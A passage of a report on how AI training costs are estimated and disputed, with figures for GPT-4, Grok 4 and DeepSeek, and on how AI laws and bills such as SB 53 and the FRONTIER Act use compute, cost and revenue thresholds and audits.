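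On average across the models studied, AI chips made up 44% of the cost, the rest of the servers 29%, the network 17% and electricity 9%. The total leaves out the data centre building, training data purchases and interest on loans for the hardware.

The cost of training Google's models is harder to calculate because Google designs its own TPU chips and has never sold them. Cottier and colleagues estimated what a TPU costs to make and what it might have sold for, then used a value in between. This gave a cost of $30 million for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. According to Epoch AI's table of training costs, that model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25. A rule based on training cost would still have ranked Gemini's run below GPT-4's. The TPU price is uncertain, but it would have to be well over twice the estimate before Gemini cost as much per operation as GPT-4.

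The rental approach is easier. Cottier and colleagues multiplied the chip-hours by the price a suitable cloud company charged for each type of chip around the model's publication date. The resulting cost estimates were on average about twice as high as those from the ownership approach. They think the rental approach overestimates what leading developers paid, since these companies seldom pay public prices. They recommend the ownership approach for frontier models wherever enough information exists.

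Training costs have grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 under the ownership approach (90% confidence interval: 2.0 to 2.9) and 2.5 a year under the rental approach. The choice of approach therefore has little effect on the trend, but it has a large effect on whether a particular model crosses a dollar threshold, so a law that used training cost would have to specify the method.

The full-development approach adds experiments, failed attempts, fine-tuning, evaluation and the pay of researchers and engineers. It takes much more work, and Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. They assumed that all this activity used between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run. To estimate staff costs, they took the contributors listed in the developers' papers, guessed what share of a full-time job each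 had spent on the model, and multiplied by typical annual pay, with a median of $330,000.

Hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total cost for these four models, staff 29% to 49% (including company shares), and energy 2% to 6%. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, partly because its paper listed 941 contributors and partly because the TPUs were cheap. Hardware for all of GPT-4's development cost $90 million, while hardware and electricity for the final run cost $40 million. If hardware was 47% to 64% of GPT-4's total, the model cost roughly $140 million to $190 million to develop, which fits Sam Altman's remark that it cost more than $100 million.

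Most of these inputs are rough. The multiplier for compute comes from evidence about the early models GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM, and about Meta's computing infrastructure, and it may well be too low for current companies. After the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public, Denain and Wu described the final run as the last step of a long, expensive process of exploration. Cottier and colleagues do not yet recommend the full-development approach as a default, because there is too little evidence.

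### The costliest known run

Cottier and colleagues expected the most expensive publicly announced model to cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. By one of Epoch AI's current measures, costs have since grown faster than their long-run trend. Its trends page, updated on 5 November 2026, gives a growth rate of 3.5 times a year, while its table of training costs still gives 2.4. The higher rate fits Epoch AI's other recent figures. If training compute grows fivefold a year and a dollar buys 49% more computing each year, costs should rise about 3.4 times a year.

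The most expensive run in the table is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts its cost at $500 million in 2023 dollars, about twelve times the cost of GPT-4, which was released a little over two years earlier. This implies that costs grew about 2.9 times a year, a rate between the two published ones. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses the same database to chart the most expensive run to date, and as of July 2026 it still shows roughly a tenfold increase since GPT-4.

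Grok 4 is probably not the most expensive training run so far. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and a database can include only runs that outsiders can estimate. Epoch AI identified the first model above 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3, in February 2025 and projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. If costs grew at the published rates after Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2026 would cost about $1.8 billion at the lower rate or $3.2 billion at the higher one. These estimates may be too high because Grok 4 was a very large run for its time.

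In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. It based this figure on the known resources behind Grok-3 and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up training for the new model. It then calculated the cost in two ways. Using rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour, the median estimate was $490 million. Adding the depreciation of purchased chips during training to the cost of electricity also gave $490 million.

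Epoch AI estimated electricity use from the chips' maximum power of 700 watts each. It roughly doubled this to account for other equipment, added a fifth for cooling and power conversion, and assumed that actual use averaged three-quarters of the maximum. The total was 310 gigawatt-hours. At Epoch AI's assumed price of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $25 million to $62 million, so even a large error in the price would hardly change the estimated cost of the training run.

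The match between the two totals suggests that $2 an hour was close to the real cost of owning and running an H100. It doesn't show whether 246 million hours is right, because both methods start from that number. If the true number of hours was twice as high, both totals would be half what they should be.

The general formula gives some reason for caution. To perform Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations in 246 million H100-hours, the chips would have to run at about 57% of their 16-bit peak speed, near the top of the range that Erben and colleagues consider normal. At the 35% utilisation used in the worked example, the run would have taken about 400 million chip-hours and cost around $800 million at $2 an hour. The difference could arise because xAI ran its chips very efficiently or did much of the work in 8 bits, or because the estimate of either the operations or the hours is inaccurate.

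Epoch AI's estimates of operations and chip-hours rest largely on public statements by xAI. Epoch AI describes these statements as often vague and attaches significant uncertainty to both estimates. xAI could replace most of the assumptions with figures from its own logs and invoices, and so could a regulator with the power to see those records.

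## Why published training costs disagree

Access to company records would narrow these estimates, but published training costs would still disagree because people use "training cost" to mean different things: the value that chips lose during one run, the price of renting them, everything a company spent developing a model, or the price of buying the whole cluster. For the same model, the largest of these can be twenty times the smallest. Most public disputes over what a model cost are about which of these to count.

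### GPT-4, from $40 million to $800 million

Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, counting only electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* estimated $78 million for the same run using cloud rental prices, which also cover the cloud company's buildings, staff and profit. Neither figure includes experiments or the pay of OpenAI's researchers.

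Sam Altman's remark that GPT-4 cost "more than" $100 million is harder to interpret. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) reports it as a training cost and calls it vague. Both estimates above are too low if Altman meant only the final run, but if he meant all of development, his remark fits the wider total that Cottier and colleagues' figures imply.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) puts the cost of GPT-4 at €457 million, or about $490 million at the exchange rate it used. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, wanted to know how much capital a developer needs to build such a model. It therefore counted the full price of 25,000 chips (€289 million) and of the networking and other hardware around them (€124 million), without subtracting what the hardware would still be worth after the run. It added €41 million for a year's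 labour, assuming that half of OpenAI's 2022 staff costs went on GPT-4, and €2 million for electricity.

One of its reasons was that cloud companies often had no cluster large enough for a frontier run, so developers had to buy their own chips. This reason fits OpenAI poorly. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft owned the data centres in which OpenAI trained its models in 2024, and OpenAI had few chips of its own. If the arrangement was the same in 2022, when OpenAI trained GPT-4, Microsoft paid for the hardware and could keep using it for years.

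| Figure for GPT-4 | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Cottier and colleagues | Hardware value lost during the final run, plus electricity |
| $78 million | AI Index | Final run at cloud rental prices |
| More than $100 million | Altman | Not stated |
| $140–190 million | Implied by Cottier and colleagues | Final run, experiments and staff |
| €457 million | The Future Society | Buying the hardware, a year's labour and electricity |
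| $800 million | Cottier and colleagues | Buying the hardware |

Differences in coverage explain most of this spread, but not the gap between the last two rows. Both estimates start from about 25,000 chips, yet The Future Society puts the hardware cost at about $450 million and Cottier and colleagues put it at $800 million. The Future Society assumed a price of $12,500 per chip and added 43% for the surrounding equipment. Cottier and colleagues used higher prices and a larger markup for servers and networking. Invoices would settle the disagreement over prices and markups.

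The choice of method can also change which model looks more expensive. Using rental prices, the AI Index estimated that Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million to train, well over twice its estimate for GPT-4. Under the ownership method, the estimate for Gemini Ultra is $30 million, less than for GPT-4. A law with a $100 million threshold would have covered Gemini Ultra but not GPT-4 under the rental method, and neither model under the ownership method.

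### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released V3, a model that rivalled leading American ones on many benchmarks, and gave its training cost as $5.576 million. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and that figure became famous, with commentators comparing it to the billions that American companies were spending.

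DeepSeek explained the figure in its technical report on V3. Pre-training took 2.664 million hours on H800 chips, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The company multiplied the 2.788 million total hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It said the result covered only V3's official training and excluded earlier research and ablation experiments, in which engineers remove or change one part of a design to see its effect. The figure also leaves out staff pay.

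The reported 2.664 million chip-hours are believable. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6PD formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To finish in that time, each chip had to average 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second. The H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly than an H100 but calculates as fast, so this is about 35% of its 16-bit peak, an ordinary utilisation. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8 bits, which makes that speed easier to reach. The weights are public, so anyone can confirm the number of parameters, but only DeepSeek knows how many tokens it used.

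The best-known reply came from SemiAnalysis (2025), a chip-industry research firm, which estimated DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. It believed that DeepSeek had access to around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and had ordered many more H20s, another version of the chip made for China. If the $1.6 billion covered only the first 20,000 chips, each would have cost $80,000, far more than the $32,000 per installed chip in the GPT-4 estimate, so the total probably includes some of the H20s. DeepSeek shared the hardware with High-Flyer, and the two used it for financial trading, answering users' questions, research and training.

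Both figures could be right, even though the larger is almost 300 times the smaller. Twenty thousand chips provide about 175 million chip-hours a year, of which V3's training would have used 1.6%. DeepSeek gave a fair price for one run and was open about what it had left out. SemiAnalysis was right that a company starting with nothing could not have produced V3 for $5.6 million, but its own figure is an outsider's estimate of what one company owned and is of little use for estimating the cost of any one model. The error was to compare the cost of one company's final run with other companies' total spending.

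A fairer comparison uses the same method for both models. At rental prices, V3 cost $5.6 million to train and GPT-4 cost $78 million, about 14 times as much. Most of the difference is because GPT-4's training took more than six times as many operations. The remaining factor of about two could plausibly come from V3's newer generation of chips. V3 was still cheap to train for such a capable model, but the gap was much smaller than in the headlines.

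A similar confusion followed in September 2025, when DeepSeek published a paper on R1 in the journal *Nature* and put the training cost at $294,000, or 147,000 H800-hours at $2 each. An experimental predecessor called R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, creating training data took 5,000, and R1 took 41,000. But DeepSeek had built R1 on V3's base model, and the $294,000 covered only the work done on top of that model. By DeepSeek's method, V3 and R1 together cost about $5.9 million.

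In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) criticised the V3 figure for also omitting the cost of training the R1 model that DeepSeek had used to improve V3 by distillation. They concluded that the true cost was much greater than $6 million. DeepSeek had not yet published R1's cost, which would add only about 5% to V3's unless the version used to improve V3 cost much more than the one released. The experiments that DeepSeek never priced were probably a larger omission.

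### How much spending falls outside the final run

Nobody has published the cost of DeepSeek's experiments, but there are estimates for three other companies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what each company spent on all computing for research and development (R&D) with what it spent on the final training runs of the models it released.

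| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals for the two Chinese companies come from documents they published before selling shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. AI companies rarely disclose how they use their computing, so without these filings there would have been no total to divide by. The filings did not give the cost of individual runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it from the training compute of models released about one quarter after the spending, reasoning that companies pay for a run some months before the release.

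The researchers converted operations into dollars with the formula for cost per chip-hour, assuming a price of $1.50 to $3 and utilisation of 15% to 35% in pre-training. They assumed lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for good answers, because the model spends much of that stage generating text. Because none of these inputs was certain, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges.

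These estimates are uncertain. MiniMax's result depends heavily on one video generator, Hailuo 02, whose training cost has a median estimate of $18 million and a 90% confidence interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls from 22.6% to about 12%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12% figure is too low because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's final runs but could not remove its experiments from the total. Z.ai's share may be too high because its reported spending covers fees to outside computing companies but not the hardware it owns.

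OpenAI's figure is the least certain of the three. Epoch AI took the company's spending from press reports about documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of that year. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. If the company spread the cost over three years instead, its R&D spending would be $6 billion and the share spent on final runs would be about 8%.

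The cost of GPT-4.5, probably the largest run in the sample, is uncertain too. Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Multiplying the low values gives about $130 million and multiplying the high values gives about $1.2 billion, though neither extreme is likely.

Even with errors of this size, final runs probably made up well under half of R&D compute spending at all three companies. Total R&D compute spending was four to ten times the cost of the final runs, whereas Cottier and colleagues had assumed a factor of 1.2 to 4 for the development of a single model. The company totals are broader because they also include basic research and models that were never released. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

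If DeepSeek resembled MiniMax or Z.ai, V3's $5.6 million would correspond to roughly $25 million to $45 million of R&D computing. The comparison is loose, but it is a more useful guide to the cost of developing such a model than either number in the original dispute.

Denain and Wu also tested the idea that followers need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this idea. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to distil the model. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

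Total spending by the largest developers has since grown sharply. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, in an entry dated 18 November 2026, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. The total for 2023 was $433 million. The current annual rate is about 80 times the estimated cost of training Grok 4, the most expensive known training run, but it includes the computing used to serve Claude's customers.

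Anthropic's stock-market filing gives a partial breakdown of its computing costs. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Free access to Claude took at most an estimated $640 million. The remaining $5.93 billion or more went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic treats its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides their cost.

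If final runs took the same share of that remainder as at the three companies above, they cost Anthropic between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion in six months. A rule could therefore put its half-year spending at $9 billion, $6 billion or around $1 billion, depending on the definition. Spending can also rise faster than the amount of computing, because prices vary. After demand exceeded its supply, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

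### What a common standard would count

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for a standard that would be practical and hard to game. The principles cover the technical costs of curating data and of building and testing a model, but exclude staff pay and hardware purchases. A figure calculated this way would therefore still be lower than a company's development spending.

Casper and colleagues' first principle is to count everything a project uses, including work that contributed nothing directly to the released model. If a developer abandons three runs that cost $30 million each and then completes one for $100 million, the model's cost is $190 million. Guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would leave out the abandoned runs and give $100 million, as would a narrow reading of "final training run". Casper and colleagues call this exclusion a loophole, because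 a developer that trains several versions and keeps the best one has used all of them to get its result.

The cost of shared research is harder to assign. If a company spends $200 million on a technique and uses it in five models, the standard could require counting the whole sum toward the first model, a fifth toward each, or none of it. Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is inevitable. Because so little R&D spending goes to final training runs, the ambiguous costs could exceed all the costs that are easy to count.

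Distillation and synthetic data, meaning training data generated by a model, also count under the first principle. A developer that trains a large teacher to produce a small model must include the teacher's cost, but the European Commission lets developers leave it out. The principle can be awkward to apply, as with V3 and R1, because V3 learned from an R1 model and R1 was built on V3's base. An accountant could include both in the cost of either model, but would have to avoid counting the same hours twice.

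The second principle exempts open resources that a developer obtains free from others, such as a downloaded model or dataset. Their original cost is often impossible to establish, and anyone can use them. A company that spends $5 million improving a free model that cost someone else $100 million would report $5 million. The FRONTIER Act would count the original run toward the compute total. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that regulators may want separate rules for very capable open models, since modest further training can change what these models do.

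They also suggest an exception for a developer's own recent releases, such as those from the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished base model, download it again and report only the cost of finishing it. The exemption does not cover access that a developer buys. If a company pays to generate training data with a rival's model, it must count the fee, but it apparently need not count a share of the rival's training costs. The reported cost of the same distilled model would then be much higher if its developer owned the teacher model that generated the data.

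Under the third principle, developers may exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing images of child abuse from training data or testing for threats to national security. Counting this work would penalise careful developers by pushing them towards the threshold. But much post-training makes a model both safer and more useful, and companies would have a reason to label it as safety work. Casper and colleagues would require developers to give an auditable argument that any excluded work did not also improve the model's abilities.

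The fourth principle allows reasonable estimates, and the fifth requires an itemised report that explains and justifies them. A developer that buys answers from another company's model knows the price but has to estimate the number of operations. The report would also show which items the developer left out and why. Such a report for V3 would have listed DeepSeek's experiments and the teacher model separately, which would have made much of the argument unnecessary.

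The sixth principle is to set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that crossing either one triggers the duties. Hiring experts to write training data is expensive but takes no training operations, while generating the data with a model is cheap but takes many. With only one threshold, a developer could stay below it by choosing whichever kind of data counts less towards it. A standard therefore also has to count payments for human-written data, which is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of human labour.

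Finally, Casper and colleagues want regulators to revise both thresholds and accounting rules often, perhaps every three or six months. Falling chip prices are a good reason to revise them. But a large training run can take nearly half a year, and a developer should not have to start a run under one threshold and finish it under another. Any change would therefore need to include a transition period or apply only to new projects.

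The principles do not settle how to treat families of models. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a base model and another $5 million on each of four versions of it. Each version needed the base, so each cost $105 million to produce, but the company spent only $120 million altogether. Dividing the cost of the base equally would put each version at $30 million, and a developer could then escape a $50 million threshold by releasing more versions. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers might regulate the developer or the whole family instead. This seems sensible for audits, since closely related models usually behave alike and auditors could examine their common features just once.

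### Who gains from a low or a high figure

A threshold gives developers close to it a reason to report a low cost. They may also want to look efficient, since a low figure can impress customers and embarrass competitors. DeepSeek benefited from looking efficient, whether or not it intended to. A developer can lower its total without lying by moving work from the final run into earlier experiments, training a teacher model under another project's budget, or choosing the ownership method when its chips are cheap.

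High figures can also serve the interests of those who cite them. A company raising money can present heavy spending as a lead that others will struggle to close. Meyer reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in August 2023 that models costing more than $1 billion would appear in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for all of OpenAI's final runs in its 2024 sample is about $500 million. Amodei's forecast may have been too high, or he may have been including more than final runs. High figures can help advocates too, because a large estimate of investment makes the cost of complying with a law look small by comparison. This suited The Future Society's case for stricter rules.

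A company could honestly report billions of dollars in development spending to investors and a few hundred million in training costs to a regulator. To compare the two figures, someone has to see how the company got from one to the other.

Different people could check different parts of a published training cost. A cloud company can confirm how many chip-hours it billed, but not necessarily which model they were used to train. Financial auditors examine a company's total spending, but ordinary accounts do not list the cost of each training run. Securities regulators do not vouch for the figures either. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has approved the prospectus or "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of it.

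An AI auditor with access to both the accounts and the training logs could list every large run, add the experiments, the computing that serves customers and the idle time, and see whether the total matched the company's computing bill. A developer that moved costs out of a final run would then have to show them somewhere else. This check is harder when a company owns its chips and publishes no accounts, as DeepSeek did when it released V3. The company's logs would then be almost the only evidence, and an auditor would have to compare them with its chip purchases and the data centres' electricity use.

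## Which measures of size laws and bills use

California and New York tried to use training cost as a measure in law, but neither state uses it today. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill in 2024, and New York rewrote its act before it took effect. The remaining rules use the number of operations in training, often together with a company's revenue or its total spending on AI.

| Rule | Status | Measure of size | Outside audit |
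|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 FLOP | Not in the Act itself |
| US executive order of 2023 | Rescinded January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | No |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million training cost | Yearly |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | Rewritten | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million training cost | No |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million yearly revenue | No |
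| New York RAISE Act, as amended | From January 2027 | As in California | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | Compute and revenue | Yearly from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | 10^26 FLOP, then revenue and AI spending over 36 months | In the upper two tiers |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal | 10^25 FLOP, and either $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion AI research spending a year | Regular review |

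### Compute alone

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold, for instance because a great many businesses use it.

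The Act doesn't require an outside auditor, but a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, asks for independent evaluators. The code makes exceptions for models no riskier than ones already assessed, and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

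A third is a high threshold. DeepSeek's work to turn V3 into the reasoning model R1 took about 5% as many chip-hours as training V3. Another company that had done the same work on V3's public weights would have stayed far below the threshold, even though R1 behaved very differently from V3.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the American threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European one. Developers of models above it had to tell the Department of Commerce about their training plans, how they protected their models' weights and their safety test results. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the European threshold but would have been well below this one. The order also set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. State laws still use the 10^26 figure, but none of the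 later American rules in the table kept the lower threshold for biology.

Some members of Congress still support using compute alone as the measure of size. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would place its compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update.

### Compute and training cost

California's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers were to calculate the cost using average cloud prices at the start of training. This is the rental method, so a company could not have fallen below the cost threshold by owning cheap chips. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted separately if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

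A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $160 million at $2 per chip-hour, so in 2024 the dollar test would seldom have excluded a model that met the compute test. If rental prices fell as fast as chips improved, the cost of such a run would drop below $100 million within two years, and the bill would no longer cover it. The bill let a state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027, but the $100 million threshold could change only with inflation.

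An early draft of SB 1047 tried to allow for better training methods. According to the essay *Thoughts on SB 1047*, the draft also covered models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP if they were expected to perform as well as 2024 models trained with more. Developers could claim an exemption if they determined that a model could not cause massive harm. Legislators later removed this exemption. *Thoughts on SB 1047* argues that removing it raised the cost of the bill without improving safety.

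The final bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, take reasonable care to prevent critical harm and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom objected that the bill covered only "the most expensive and large-scale models". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in risky settings.

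Newsom's first objection applies to any threshold based on size. Yet exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP and adds a test of company revenue, a measure even less directly related to what a model can do. Its duties were much lighter, with no shutdown requirement and no yearly audit. The duties probably mattered to him at least as much as the way the earlier bill measured size.

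New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar pair of tests for a model, 10^26 FLOP and $100 million. A company became a "large developer" once it had spent over $5 million on computing for one such model and over $100 million on such models in total. The act also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Large developers had to write a safety protocol, review it every year and report incidents within 72 hours, but they did not have to hire an auditor.

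### Compute and revenue

SB 53 bases a developer's duties on training compute and revenue. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The law doesn't require an audit, but these larger developers must disclose to what extent they used outside assessors.

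New York's amended act closely follows California's design, with the same $500 million threshold, but keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois went further with SB 315, which will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so.

The Illinois auditors will check whether a company complies with its own safety policies, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Technology trade groups, including a network backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed the bill, but the Illinois House passed it unanimously. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, which Transformer interprets as a sign that they don't expect it to be onerous. They might also have endorsed it because it binds their rivals, so their support is only weak evidence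 about the cost of complying.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and also cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. All three enacted state laws exempt developers that sell very little from writing a framework, however large their models are. The Illinois law also exempts them from hiring an auditor.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has the most elaborate tests of size. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, calls the bill "risk-based" and says its tiers depend on the developer's size, so the sponsors treat size as a stand-in for risk.

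| Tier | Size test | Outside examination | Standard the examiner applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | None | None |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Yearly audit | The company's own published framework |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Yearly audit and continuing assessment by a licensed verifier | Whether expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |

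The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives joins the revenue and spending tests with "and", so a developer must meet both to enter a tier. Both totals include affiliates, cover the previous 36 months and are recalculated on the first day of each month. Spread evenly over three years, $1 billion is about $330 million a year and $10 billion is about $3.3 billion a year.

Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would pass the top spending line in less than a year. The Chinese developer Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing in the year to June 2025. At that rate, it would spend about $650 million in three years, so it would stay in the lowest tier, even with a model above 10^26 FLOP, unless its staff and other costs were very large.

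#### What each tier must do

Every frontier developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers the model's intended uses, the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments and how much outsiders were involved. A developer must report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours. If the incident puts people in imminent danger, the developer must alert law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering it.

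A large developer also has to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, register with the Department of Commerce, and send the department a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Once a year it must hire an auditor to check whether it has followed the framework. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, though the developer may require it to read documents on the premises and take no copies.

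Only very large developers must retain a licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, and they choose it themselves. The verifier reports at least every six months, to the company and the government at the same time, on whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate. The company then has 14 days to describe how it will correct any problems, and the verifier has another seven to give a written opinion on that plan. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Commerce can revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to be inadequately protected.

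Moving from the middle tier to the top therefore changes the standard of the examination as well as its intensity. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, compares the two examinations to grading an essay. He says a glance shows whether a student answered the question, while judging the argument takes real work. A large company with a weak framework could pass every yearly audit. Commerce would limit how weak frameworks can be by setting minimum requirements, but only the very largest companies would have an independent party judge whether their precautions are good enough.

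The emergency powers don't depend on spending. The Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier developer's model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. By default, the order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. This partly addresses the problem of distilled copies, which would probably fall below the ordinary compute threshold. But the order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people knowingly acting with them, so a rival that had distilled the model on its own might not be bound.

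#### Problems with the thresholds

King points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it had any revenue. It would not be a very large developer, because the "and" in that definition requires revenue as well as spending. If it had taken in less than $50 million, it would not be a large developer either, so it would not need an auditor of any kind.

King would replace "and" with "or", so that meeting either test was enough. This would close the gap, but it would also put any company with $5 billion of revenue over three years and one model trained above the compute threshold in the top tier, even if AI was a sideline. Dropping the revenue test and keeping the spending test would cover the research company without that side effect. The research company might have trouble paying a verifier out of revenue, but a developer that has raised $10 billion can presumably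 find the money.

The bill defines AI development spending as amounts "paid or incurred" for development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for them. On a plain reading, chips bought for development count at their full price, so a developer cannot lower its total by spreading the purchase over several years. Including security and evaluation is less sensible, because a company near a spending threshold would move closer to it by hiring more safety testers. Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out work done only to reduce risk. A company that trains models and serves customers on the same chips would still have to decide how much of the cost to count as development.

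The bill also lets Commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them. Officials must review them at least every two years, taking into account better algorithms, better hardware and the changing cost of training. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, because they let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. King wants Commerce to be able to raise or lower that threshold. He would also let a model qualify through high scores on benchmarks chosen by the department.

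The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the clause is aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. This would change who faces an audit. A company with $600 million of yearly revenue and $500 million of AI spending over three years is above the revenue threshold used in California and New York but would not reach the FRONTIER Act's middle tier. A company with $100 million of revenue and $2 billion of AI spending, both over three years, would reach that tier but is far below the states' threshold.

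The bill has not become law. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The Democrats then won majorities in both chambers. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) said it was still unclear what form Congress's future work on AI would take.

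### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

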